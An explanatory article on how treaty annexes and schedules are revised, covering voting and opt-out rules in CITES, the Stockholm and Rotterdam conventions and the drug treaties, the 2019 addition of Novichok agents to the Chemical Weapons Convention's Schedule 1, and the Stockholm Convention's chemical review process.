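# Treaty annexes and schedules revised by a conference of the parties

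## What is a revisable treaty annex?

A revisable treaty annex is a list or set of numbers within a treaty that the member states can change by a simpler procedure than the one for the main text. The main text sets out the general duties, and the annex specifies what they apply to, such as chemicals, drugs, animal species or catch quotas. Some treaties call the annex a schedule or an appendix, and the three words mean the same here. A decision to add an item is called a listing, and once it takes effect, the treaty's duties cover that item.

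Treaties on chemical weapons, narcotics, wildlife, whaling and pollution all use revisable annexes. The design suits fields where states can agree on a rule for decades but the relevant facts keep changing, as when chemists make new compounds or animal populations shrink. Artificial intelligence may be another such field. A cap on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or a list of dangerous capabilities would soon be outdated in a text that takes years to amend.

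### Why main texts change slowly

Amending a treaty's main text usually takes two stages. Delegates first adopt the amendment at a meeting, but that vote alone does not bind any state. Each government then gets any approval its constitution requires, often from a parliament, and sends a formal acceptance to the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records and notifies the parties of changes. The amendment takes effect only when enough states have sent their acceptances.

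Ratification can delay even a tiny change to a treaty. In June 1979, the parties to CITES, the *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973), agreed to insert the words "and adopt financial provisions" into one article. The amendment needed acceptances from 34 of the 50 states that were then parties, and it took effect only in April 1987, nearly eight years later. It applied only to the states that had accepted it and to those that joined the treaty afterwards. Under Article XV of the convention (Centre for International Law, 1973), a change to the main species lists takes effect 90 days after the meeting that adopts it. Both kinds of change need a two-thirds vote of the parties present and voting, but changes to the lists take effect sooner because they don't need ratification.

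The Basel Convention on hazardous waste shows a starker contrast, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025). In September 1995 its parties adopted a ban on waste shipments from richer to poorer countries as an amendment to the convention, and the ban entered into force in December 2019. In May 2019 they added certain plastic wastes to the convention's lists, and that change was in effect by January 2021. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of annexes, and the CITES example is a fairer one, because a trade ban is a much bigger demand on a government than a new entry on a list.

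In many treaties, a change to an annex can bind a government that stays silent, without ratification. One example is the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down slowly and travel far. According to the secretariat's summary, *Amendments*, the parties can change the main text by a three-quarters vote if they fail to reach agreement, but three-quarters of them must then ratify the change. The same vote can add a chemical to the lists in the annexes. A government that does nothing for a year stays outside the new main text but is bound by the new listing, unless it chose a different rule for listings when it joined (discussed below).

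The gap between amending a treaty's main text and revising its annexes is widest in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under its *Article XV Amendments*, a change to the main text needs votes in favour from a majority of all the parties and no votes against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change before it takes effect. A single state can therefore block an amendment by voting against it, or delay it by ratifying slowly. A change to the convention's lists of chemicals needs neither that vote nor ratification if the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommends it and no party objects within 90 days.

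Governments would be unlikely to give up ratification without some limit on what an annex can contain. Annexes added to the original Stockholm Convention must be restricted to procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, most annex provisions can be changed by a simplified procedure without ratification, but only if the change is administrative or technical. This procedure can't be used for the rules on challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another at short notice. It is always used for changes to the lists of chemicals. Calling some of these changes "technical" understates their effect, since a new entry on a list can shut down a product line.

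The Stockholm Convention has another safeguard. Three-quarters of the parties can list a chemical over the objections of the rest, but the criteria for listing are in separate annexes, which the parties can change only by consensus.

### How an item gets onto a list

Under most of these treaties, the conference of the parties (COP), the regular meeting of all the states that the treaty binds, can change the list. Each party has one vote. Where the European Union is a party, it may cast one vote for each of its member states that is also a party, provided those states do not vote separately. Under the drug conventions, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 elected states, decides instead, so most parties have no vote on a given listing.

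A listing typically goes through five steps: nomination, expert review, recommendation, decision and entry into force.

Any party can usually make a nomination. A CITES party must submit its proposal at least 150 days before the meeting. Under the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* of 1961, the World Health Organization (WHO) can also start the process. Under the *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (1998), which covers trade in pesticides and industrial chemicals, review instead begins when countries in at least two regions have reported banning or severely restricting the chemical at home. Developing countries can also propose a pesticide formulation that is causing harm under local conditions of use.

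The treaties differ most in expert review. Stockholm and Rotterdam each have a standing review committee that checks nominated chemicals against the criteria. Governments propose experts for the committee, and the COP appoints them with regard to geographical balance. For psychotropic drugs, the WHO carries out the review and sends the Commission an assessment with recommendations on control measures, as *The Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, a commentary on the 1971 text, explains. Under CITES, whose text provides no such committee for proposals, the secretariat consults the parties and interested bodies, then circulates the replies at least 30 days before the meeting. In the chemical weapons procedure, the Director-General, who heads the treaty's secretariat, has 60 days to assess what a proposed change would do.

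The weight of the resulting recommendation also varies by treaty. The Stockholm Convention's committee tries for consensus and can fall back on a two-thirds vote of its members, but it only advises, and the COP may refuse. The Executive Council's recommendation on a chemical weapons list becomes the decision if no party objects. Otherwise, the full conference takes up the matter.

After the COP decides to amend an annex, the change takes effect only after a wait. Under the Stockholm Convention, for example, the review committee recommended banning PFHxS, a group of industrial chemicals, with no exemptions, and the COP adopted the ban in June 2022. The depositary, the UN Secretary-General, sent out the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A to the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2022) on 16 November 2022. The one-year waiting period ran from that notice, so the five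 months before it was sent added to the wait.

### Adopting a change and being bound by it

The vote needed to adopt a listing is a separate matter from which states the listing binds. A state that is outvoted on a listing can still avoid being bound by it.

The main voting rules are consensus and qualified majority. Under consensus, the chair declares a decision adopted if no party present formally objects, so one objector can block it. A qualified majority is a threshold above one half, usually two-thirds or three-quarters of the parties "present and voting", which excludes abstentions. If 90 parties vote yes, 45 vote no and 40 abstain, the decision meets a two-thirds threshold, although just over half of the parties present voted for it.

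Some listings bind every party. Others bind every party except those that refuse in writing by a deadline (an opt-out). Depending on the treaty, this refusal is called an objection, a reservation or a notification of non-acceptance. Still other listings bind a party only once that party has accepted them (an opt-in).

Under the Stockholm Convention, a new listing by default binds every party that does not opt out within one year. However, a state may declare on joining that it will opt in instead, so that no new listing binds it until it ratifies that listing. The United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, the official status record, lists 186 parties, 18 of which have such a declaration in force, including China, India, Russia, Canada and Australia. For these states, a change to the annex works much like an ordinary amendment. The depositary announced a first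 batch of new listings in August 2009, and China ratified them in December 2013.

States also use the opt-out. Three listings that the COP adopted in May 2023 took effect in February 2025, and the United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annex A* (2025) lists six parties that had refused one or more of them, including the European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom. A government may refuse a listing for reasons other than disliking it. When the European Commission (2003) proposed that the EU join the convention, it wanted a duty to refuse any listing that EU law had not yet implemented by the end of the year, to avoid breaching the convention.

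The voting rule for a listing tends to go with whether states can opt out of it. States have mostly insisted on consensus, or something near it, when a listing binds every party, as in the Rotterdam Convention, but have mostly kept a right to opt out when a majority can outvote them, as in CITES. Treaties rarely let a majority bind the states that voted against a listing. The table has two examples, the 1961 drug convention and the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer. The same can happen under the Chemical Weapons Convention if an objection sends a proposal to the full conference.

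| Treaty | What a listing triggers | Adopting vote | Who is bound | Months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declarations and inspections; for Schedule 1, a near-total ban on making or holding the chemical | No objection within 90 days to the Executive Council's recommendation; otherwise the conference decides, by two-thirds if consensus fails | All parties | About 6 from notice of approval, unless the Council or conference sets another period |
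| Stockholm Convention, 2001 | Annex A: end production and use. Annex B: restrict them. Annex C: cut unintentional releases | Consensus; failing that, three-quarters of parties present and voting | All except those that opt out within a year; parties with an opt-in declaration only after ratifying | 12 from the depositary's notice |
| Rotterdam Convention, 1998, Annex III | Each party must state whether it accepts imports; exporting countries must respect the answer | Consensus only | All parties | Whatever date the decision sets |
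| CITES, 1973, Appendices I and II | Appendix I: trade only in exceptional circumstances. Appendix II: trade with export permits | Two-thirds of parties present and voting | All except those that enter a reservation within 90 days | 3 from the end of the meeting |
| Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961 | For most listed drugs: medical and scientific use only, with licences and trade permits | Majority of Commission members present and voting, under the Commission's own rules; the treaty sets no threshold | All parties | 0: effective when each party receives the notice |
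| Convention on Psychotropic Substances, 1971 | Licences, prescriptions and trade controls, graded over four schedules | Two-thirds of all Commission members | All, but a party may in exceptional circumstances give notice that it will apply only a minimum set of controls | About 6 from the notice |
| Whaling convention, 1946 | Catch limits, closed seasons, protected species and similar rules | Three-quarters of members voting | All except those that object in time | 3 from the notice; 6 or slightly more if any government objects |
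| Montreal Protocol, 1987, adjustments | A new limit on production and consumption of a substance already listed | Consensus; failing that, two-thirds of parties present and voting, with a majority among developing countries and another among the rest | All parties | 6 from the depositary's notice, unless the decision sets another date |

The periods in the last column start at different points, so comparing them takes some care. The CITES period runs from the close of the meeting, and the Stockholm period runs from the depositary's notice. The notice for the May 2023 Stockholm listings went out only in February 2024, so they took effect about 21 months after the vote. The Rotterdam parties, who met separately in the same two weeks of May 2023, listed the pesticide terbufos with effect from 22 October, a little over five months later, according to the decision published by the UK government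 (2024). The Montreal row covers only adjustments, since adding a new substance to that treaty still requires an amendment and ratification.

An annex can be harder to change than the main text. According to *Amendments*, the secretariat's account of the Rotterdam Convention's rules, the parties can amend the treaty itself by a three-quarters vote as a last resort, but they can add a listing to Annex III only by consensus. Once the COP agrees to a listing, it binds every party from the same date.

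### From a ban to a duty to share information

Listing can have very different legal effects, so the stakes of a vote vary widely. When a chemical is added to Annex A of the Stockholm Convention, parties must stop making and using it, apart from any exemptions. Listing in CITES Appendix II is less strict, because trade in the species can continue under permits issued by the exporting country.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a special case because its main text already bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not a schedule names it. The schedules determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. Using a group of nerve agents to kill was therefore already illegal when states added them to the schedules in 2019. In *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, the Conference of the States Parties credits the proposal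 to add them to the United States, Canada and the Netherlands.

Listing a chemical under the Rotterdam Convention has relatively mild consequences. Each importing country decides whether to accept the chemical, refuse it or accept it under conditions, and exporting countries must ensure that their companies comply. A country that refuses imports must also stop its own production for domestic use, so that it cannot use the procedure to protect a local industry. No country has to refuse. Yet Chasek (2023), in *The Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure*, reports that many parties treat a listing as a ban, or as the first step to one, and that some producer countries and industry representatives therefore lobby against it. The COP has repeatedly considered several chemicals, including chrysotile asbestos, for years without reaching consensus.

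A weaker duty does not guarantee an easier vote. The Stockholm and Rotterdam parties met side by side in Geneva in the spring of 2025, and both considered the pesticide chlorpyrifos. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the Stockholm COP agreed to eliminate it, with a long list of temporary exemptions. The Rotterdam COP could not agree to list it, although a listing would have required only informed consent to imports. The difference in rules probably explains much of this. A government unhappy with the Stockholm decision could bargain for an exemption or opt out afterwards, and it knew that the others could call a vote. Under Rotterdam, it could not opt out once the listing passed, but its objection alone was enough to block the listing.

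## How were Novichok agents added to the chemical weapons schedules?

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention appear to have changed its three lists of chemicals only once since the treaty took effect in April 1997. In November 2019 they agreed to add Novichok agents, nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed during the Cold War, to Schedule 1, the strictest of the three. The new entries took effect almost 20 months after the first formal proposal, and two governments used their right to object during that time.

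### What the schedules do

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban covers unlisted chemicals too, because Article II defines chemical weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) falls outside the ban only if its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that use. Specialists call this rule the general-purpose criterion. Listing a chemical in the schedules adds a duty to file declarations with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty, and to admit its inspectors. The annex, as reproduced in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

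In February 2026, five European governments announced that samples from the body of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, contained epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. They concluded that it had poisoned him. Epibatidine is not on any of the schedules, but according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as use of a chemical weapon, whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory.

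Routine work on scheduled chemicals is mostly paperwork and site visits. Few states have anything to report under Schedule 1, which allows only small amounts for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. By the end of March 2026, 24 parties had declared activities planned for that year at Schedule 1 facilities (OPCW, 2026). Schedules 2 and 3 cover more of ordinary industry. Parties must declare planned activities at relevant plants at least 60 days before each calendar year begins, so declarations for 2026 were due on 1 November 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

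Section A of the convention's Annex on Chemicals contains guidelines for deciding where a chemical belongs. They weigh the danger it poses as a weapon against its ordinary usefulness:

- **Schedule 1** is for chemicals that states have developed, produced, stockpiled or used as weapons, and for others that pose a high risk. A chemical may pose a high risk because it closely resembles one already on the schedule, because it is toxic enough and otherwise suitable for use as a weapon, or because it is the final-stage precursor of a listed chemical. The guidelines also ask whether it has little or no permitted use.
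- **Schedule 2** is for chemicals that pose a significant risk, either as possible weapons or as important precursors, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities.
- **Schedule 3** is for chemicals that have served as weapons, could do so, or matter in making other listed chemicals, but that industry may produce in bulk. Phosgene, a gas that armies used in the First World War and that manufacturers now use to make plastics, is one of them.

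None of these tests has a numerical cut-off. The guidelines list criteria for governments to consider and leave room for judgement about what counts as a high or significant risk.

### The procedure in Article XV

Only a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can propose a change to its schedules. Under paragraph 5 of Article XV, the party sends the text and supporting information to the Director-General, who promptly passes them to all the parties and to the Executive Council. The Director-General then has 60 days to evaluate every consequence the change could have for the convention and its implementation.

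The Council has 90 days after receiving the proposal to recommend, with reasons, that the parties adopt or reject it. Any party then has 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, the proposal is adopted or rejected as the Council recommended.

A single objection to either recommendation sends the proposal to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, the treaty's COP, which treats it as a matter of substance. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members should decide such matters by consensus if they can. If they can't, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours to seek agreement, after which two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. An objector can therefore force a delay and a debate, but it can't veto the proposal alone.

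Only votes cast count, so a decision can pass with the support of less than half the members. In June 2018 the Conference tasked the OPCW's secretariat with identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria, with 82 of the 193 members voting in favour (Orakhelashvili, 2020). Russia called the decision illegitimate, partly because the other 111 had not supported it.

After approval, the Director-General notifies the parties, and the change takes effect 180 days later unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets a different period. Article XV has no procedure for opting out, so a government that loses the vote must comply or leave the convention. If nobody objects, the process should take about a year.

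### From Salisbury to two rival proposals

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The British government told the Executive Council nine days later that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either through a deliberate attack or by losing control of its own materials. It also accused Russia of failing for years to declare chemical weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia rejected these accusations. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* traces the diplomacy that followed. Kelle, a senior policy officer at the OPCW until the end of 2019, wrote the study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

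Britain asked the OPCW for technical help. An OPCW team took its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed that the chemical was the one Britain had reported. It was not on any of the schedules. The OPCW did not call it a Novichok in the published summary and has generally avoided the word in its documents since.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, looked at reports of Novichok agents in 2011 but found nothing it could verify, and the published accounts contradicted one another. The schedules stayed the same. An attack in 2018 then put the question on the agenda and provided the first evidence that OPCW laboratories could check for themselves.

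Guatemala was the first state to raise a possible change to the schedules, at a Council meeting on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later, Russia itself recommended that the Director-General prepare a draft decision to amend them. Neither step began the formal amendment procedure, because Article XV requires a formal proposal from a party. That summer, the Scientific Advisory Board advised the OPCW to consider whether new nerve agents and their precursors warranted changes to the schedules. The advice came out just after a second exposure, on 30 June in the nearby town of Amesbury, which killed Dawn Sturgess.

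The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018 to add two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. The Director-General issued an evaluation on 14 December and found no obstacle to listing either family. On 14 January 2019, the Council agreed by consensus to recommend adoption. The OPCW's *Recommendation for a Change to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the Council's view that the proposal met the guidelines. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus but did not block it.

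By then Russia had made its own proposal, on 29 November 2018, to add five groups of chemicals to Schedule 1 as a single package. Two of the groups overlapped with the joint proposal, and another consisted of compounds described in patents that the US Army obtained in the 1980s. The Director-General's evaluation found that one of the five did not meet the Schedule 1 guidelines. According to Kelle, the Council saw no obstacle to the other four, but Russia had tied them to the fifth. On 25 February 2019 the Council voted to reject the whole package.

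### The compromise of November 2019

On 9 April 2019, a few days before the 90-day period on the joint proposal was due to end, Russia objected to the recommendation to approve it. Burundi objected to the recommendation to reject Russia's package. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference, which would meet in November.

The two sides and the OPCW's secretariat held talks over the summer. Russia wanted to merge everything into one amendment, but the three sponsors of the joint proposal refused. Russia did drop the group of chemicals that had failed the evaluation, and on 24 September it submitted a modified proposal with the other four groups. According to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the modified proposal took account of both the Director-General's evaluation and the Council's discussion.

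On 27 November 2019 the Conference of the States Parties adopted the two proposals together by consensus, as separate decisions. In the first, it noted that a toxic chemical outside the schedules had been used in Salisbury, with a second exposure in Amesbury, but it did not blame anyone. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, pointed out that the change to the schedules was the first in the convention's history, China Daily reported.

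| Step | Time allowed | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party submits proposal | None set | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council's recommendation | 90 days | Adopt, 14 January 2019 | Reject, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection | 90 days | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
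| Conference decision | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019, in modified form |
| Notice to all parties | None set | 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 |
| Entry into force | 180 days from notice | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal would have been approved in mid-April 2019 and in force by about October. The objection delayed the change by roughly eight months. The schedule still gained both chemical families that the sponsors had proposed, along with four of the five groups that Russia had proposed.

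The sponsors did not call a vote, though they might well have won one, given the result of June 2018. According to CBW Events, a service that tracks chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, the dispute over the 2018 vote prevented members from adopting the OPCW's 2019 budget by consensus, and the same split was likely to affect the next budget, which was on the agenda of the November 2019 session. A second forced vote would have added to the strain. The possibility of one probably still helped produce agreement, since Russia knew that holding out for its fifth group could leave it with nothing.

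The written guidelines also made the bargain easier. The Director-General had assessed each group of chemicals Russia proposed separately against published criteria, so Russia could drop the one that failed and keep the others. Had the two sides argued over the whole package without common criteria, they might have struggled to agree on which groups to include.

### What the parties added, and what they then had to do

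The two decisions added four entries to Schedule 1. Two cover the broad families of chemicals in the joint proposal, which include the overlapping groups Russia proposed. The third is a single related chemical, and the fourth covers the compounds from the US Army's patents, which nobody has linked to the Novichok programme.

The convention has no specific rules for phasing in declarations after the list changes, so the secretariat applied the existing rules for Schedule 1 facilities. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains how they applied. A state's duties depended on whether it already had a declared facility and whether work on the new chemicals had begun.

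The largest change was for a government with an undeclared laboratory that already worked with the newly listed chemicals on a scale that now required a declaration. To continue this work into 2021, the government had to declare the facility by 2 October 2020, admit inspectors for a first visit, and conclude an agreement with the OPCW on how inspections there would run. A government planning a new facility had to declare it at least 180 days before work began. Facilities that the OPCW already knew about needed to update their entry only if details such as the location or equipment had changed, and the secretariat did not ask them to stop work in the meantime.

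From 7 June 2020, all parties had to notify the OPCW of any transfer of the new chemicals between them. Their first reports on past activities, covering the period since 7 June 2020, were due by 31 March 2021. Until that deadline, inspectors who found undeclared work with the new chemicals would note it for future monitoring, with no legal consequences. After the deadline, they would record it as an unresolved issue and keep the file open until the state declared the work.

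Each party also had to review its own laws and decide how to put the change into effect under its constitution. Even when a list change does not require ratification, governments may still need to pass legislation to implement it.

It is unclear how much work the additions created. Kelle found no count of the states that had to change their declarations, though the OPCW's later technical work on the new chemicals suggests that some did. That work included adding validated data on several of the chemicals to the database that inspectors and designated laboratories use to identify samples. The data may prove as useful as the declarations for investigating future attacks.

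### What the listing left unsettled

In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new entries took effect, Alexei Navalny was poisoned but survived. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and laboratories found a Novichok-type nerve agent in his samples. It shared features with several of the newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule.

Kelle thinks the case shows that no list of chemicals can ever be complete. He regards the schedules as a useful tool for inspection and the 2019 decisions as a rare example of cooperation between governments that were otherwise at odds. But he asks whether the amendment solved the convention's compliance problem or only hid it for a while. Governments disagreed about who had carried out the attacks of 2018 and 2020, which can't be determined by adding chemicals to a schedule. Nobody disputed that the attacks would be illegal if a state had carried them out.

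Later events support this doubt. At Russia's suggestion, an OPCW team prepared to visit the country over the Navalny poisoning, but the visit never took place. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other parties put four questions to Russia under the convention's clarification procedure. Russia replied within days with a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address the questions. It also accused several of the governments of misusing the treaty. That November, 55 parties repeated the request, but none of them demanded a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool.

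The OPCW's powers are also limited. The June 2018 decision gave its secretariat a standing task of identifying perpetrators, but only in Syria. According to the OPCW, the Director-General told the Council in March 2026 that member states would have to decide case by case on any similar arrangement for another country. Findings about the British attacks have come from Britain. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Rampling, Britain's representative at the OPCW, reported that an independent inquiry had concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for Dawn Sturgess's death. Rampling also pressed Russia to answer questions about epibatidine, this time under the part of the clarification procedure that runs through the Council.

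Adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1 narrowed one gap in what governments must declare. Before June 2020, a laboratory could work on these agents for a permitted purpose without appearing in any routine declaration. Since then, the convention's Verification Annex has required governments to declare such laboratories, except those that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. If a government leaves out a laboratory it should have declared, inspectors can establish the breach without having to prove intent. The listing can't stop a government from secretly making a small amount of poison for an assassination, because the system depends on governments reporting their own activities.

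A more practical criticism is that the revision added no precursors. All four new entries are finished toxic chemicals, and Schedule 1's list of precursors still has the same four entries, even though the Scientific Advisory Board had raised the precursors of new nerve agents in its 2018 advice. The general ban covers an unlisted precursor if someone intends it for a weapon. But unless it falls under Schedule 2 or 3, governments don't have to declare who makes it, and the OPCW has no routine way to notice unusual production or trade. Listing precursors would give earlier warning than listing the agents. It could also burden companies that use the same chemicals to make ordinary products, so each chemical would need its own justification.

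Kelle suggested leaving the convention's text unchanged and having the parties reaffirm that the general-purpose criterion applies beyond warfare between states, to cases such as assassinations. The Director-General took much the same position in a March 2026 letter about epibatidine, although such a letter carries less weight than a joint declaration by the parties.

There is no sign that any party has formally proposed another change to the schedules. In the Council statement, the Director-General dealt with epibatidine under the general ban and did not suggest adding it to a schedule. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, a still incomplete catalogue, lists no such proposal among the papers the OPCW issued between mid-September and 2 November 2026.

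## How does the Stockholm Convention list a chemical?

The Stockholm Convention's COP lists a chemical after the 31 experts on its Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee have reviewed it in three stages. The committee first checks whether the chemical has the properties of a persistent organic pollutant, then assesses whether it is likely to do serious harm far from where people release it, and finally considers what controlling it would involve. The committee meets every year and the COP every two years. By May 2025, this process had roughly tripled the original list of 12 pollutants.

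### The three annexes

Annex A bans production and use, and its exemptions apply only to parties that register for them. Annex B restricts chemicals to certain accepted uses. Its only two entries are DDT, which some countries still spray against malaria mosquitoes, and PFOS, an industrial chemical. Annex C covers pollutants that form by accident, such as dioxins from burning waste, and parties must keep reducing releases of them. The Stockholm Convention's published list has seven chemicals in Annex C, five of which are also in Annex A because companies have also made them deliberately.

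The Stockholm Convention originally listed 12 pollutants: eight pesticides (including DDT), two industrial chemicals, and dioxins and furans. Its table of later additions has 25 entries, which brings the total to 37. The COP made nine of these additions in 2009 and has made between one and three at each meeting since.

### Screening under Annex D

A party that nominates a chemical must supply evidence on the four tests in Annex D. Three of them include numerical benchmarks, but a chemical can pass every test without meeting any of the benchmarks. The table lists the tests and shows how chlorpyrifos, a widely used insecticide, performs on each.

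| Test | Numerical benchmark | Other ways to pass | Chlorpyrifos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Other evidence that the chemical lasts long enough to justify concern | Usually below the benchmark in farm soil; above it in some soils treated heavily against termites |
| Bioaccumulation | Concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water; without such data, a log Kow above 5 | High accumulation in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring data from living things | Mostly well below 5,000 in fish; log Kow close to 5 |
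| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, if the case rests on the chemical's properties or on models and it travels mainly by air | Measurements far from the source, or monitoring data that point to transport by air, water or migratory species | Half-life in air of hours, but present in polar wildlife |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data that indicate potential damage | Toxic to the nervous system |

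A half-life is the time half of a chemical takes to break down. Log Kow measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol, a solvent that behaves like body fat, than in water. It is a logarithm, so a value of 5 means the chemical dissolves 100,000 times more readily in octanol.

In January 2022 the committee agreed that chlorpyrifos met all four tests, according to IPEN's *U.N. expert committee takes action on toxic plastics additives* (2022). Chlorpyrifos looks like a doubtful candidate on the benchmarks alone, but IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, noted that it has been found in breast milk and in Arctic and Antarctic wildlife. Such findings are direct evidence of transport, so the short half-life in air did not rule it out. Toxicity was also easy to show, since the insecticide works by attacking the nervous system. The case for bioaccumulation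 was weaker and depended more on toxicity and monitoring data than on the 5,000 benchmark.

The standard of proof at this stage is low. Article 8 requires the committee to apply the tests in a "flexible and transparent way" and to weigh all the information together. Members need evidence that the chemical has the properties being tested for, but don't yet have to show that it is harming anyone in remote places.

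Committee members can also refine how they interpret a test without amending Annex D, which would require consensus among the parties. When they screened UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight, in January 2021, some doubted that being carried by drifting plastic and seabirds counted as long-range transport. The chemical passed, and the committee later wrote guidance on the question. In 2025, Finland's member could cite that guidance to argue that plastic debris was a recognised route for another group of pollutants.

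### The risk profile and the evaluation of controls

In the second stage, under Annex E, the committee compiles a risk profile covering the chemical's production, uses, releases, hazards and measured levels around the world. Members must then decide whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to cause harm to people or the environment significant enough to warrant global action. This question is harder than those in the screening, because showing that a pesticide may poison farm workers is not enough. The committee also needs a reason to think that the pesticide carried abroad will do damage.

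The convention's precautionary approach, which means acting on a serious risk before the proof is complete, has its clearest effect at this stage. Under Article 8, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal from moving forward. The rule does not specify how much evidence is enough, so members can accept it and still disagree about a chemical. Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant, stalled at this stage in January 2021 because members disagreed about its adverse effects. A year later, they still disagreed about whether the effects were significant but took a precautionary approach and moved the chemical forward, according to IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

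Chlorpyrifos also stalled in September 2022, when some committee members questioned how severe its adverse effects were. It was the only chemical under review that the committee did not advance, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *18th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2022). Eight months earlier, the committee had found that chlorpyrifos met the screening test for adverse effects. The two positions are compatible because toxicity data can be enough for the screening, but the risk profile has to establish that significant harm is likely. The committee adopted the risk profile in October 2023.

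In the third stage, under Annex F, committee members consider how well possible controls would work, whether alternatives are available and affordable, and how a ban would affect health, farming, industry and waste disposal. Annex F has no numerical tests and does not require the benefits of a ban to exceed its costs by a given amount. The committee then recommends an annex in which to list the chemical and, if it sees a need, exemptions.

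The committee discussed chlorpyrifos at this stage in September 2024, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2024) describes the debate. Germany's member, who had drafted the evaluation, said that alternatives existed for every use and that 42 countries had already banned the insecticide. Seven members wanted a ban without exemptions. A Chinese observer replied that the alternatives cost three to four times as much and worked less well. Kenya's member wanted time to test them in tropical conditions.

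Governments had already indicated which uses they might want to keep. China had mentioned use on citrus, peanuts and rice, India had mentioned locust control, and Kenya had mentioned treating cattle for ticks. The committee recommended exemptions for all of these uses, as well as for controlling sugarcane pests and protecting building foundations from termites and borers. It did not recommend an exemption for public health uses, which China and India had also raised.

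The committee can't permanently block a chemical. If it sets a proposal aside at the screening stage, a party can resubmit it. If it sets the proposal aside after the risk profile, a party must instead ask the COP to have the committee invite more information and reconsider. If the committee sets the proposal aside again at either stage, the party can take the matter to the COP, which may decide that the review should continue.

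### The COP's decision and who is bound

The secretariat must send the parties the text of a proposed listing at least six months before the COP that will consider it, so the committee has to finish in the autumn for the parties to decide the following spring. Article 8 requires the COP to take due account of the recommendation, including any scientific uncertainty, and to decide "in a precautionary manner". If the COP can't reach consensus, it can use the three-quarters vote.

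At its meeting in April and May 2025, the COP added all three chemicals recommended the previous September to Annex A, with exemptions. According to the secretariat's press release, BRS Conventions' *Making Visible the Invisible* (2025), these were chlorpyrifos; medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which manufacturers use in PVC, paints and sealants; and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, which are common in food packaging and firefighting foam.

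A party that has opted out of a listing can withdraw its refusal at any time, and the listing then applies to it. For the 18 parties with an opt-in declaration, including China and India, a listing takes effect 90 days after each party ratifies it, and there is no deadline for ratifying.

The committee members from China and India have been among the most sceptical in recent debates, even though governments that can ignore a listing under the opt-in have less reason to fight it. Trade is one likely reason, because the convention restricts bound parties' exports and imports of listed chemicals. A listing can therefore shrink a producer's markets even if its own government never ratifies it.

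### Does the committee keep politics out?

By the end of 2024, the COP had listed all 22 chemicals that the committee had recommended. It listed three more in 2025, also on the committee's recommendation, bringing the total to 25. The parties have never overruled the committee on whether to list a chemical, although in 2025 they allowed exemptions that it had not recommended. Defenders of expert review could cite this record as proof that scientific review determines the outcome before the parties meet.

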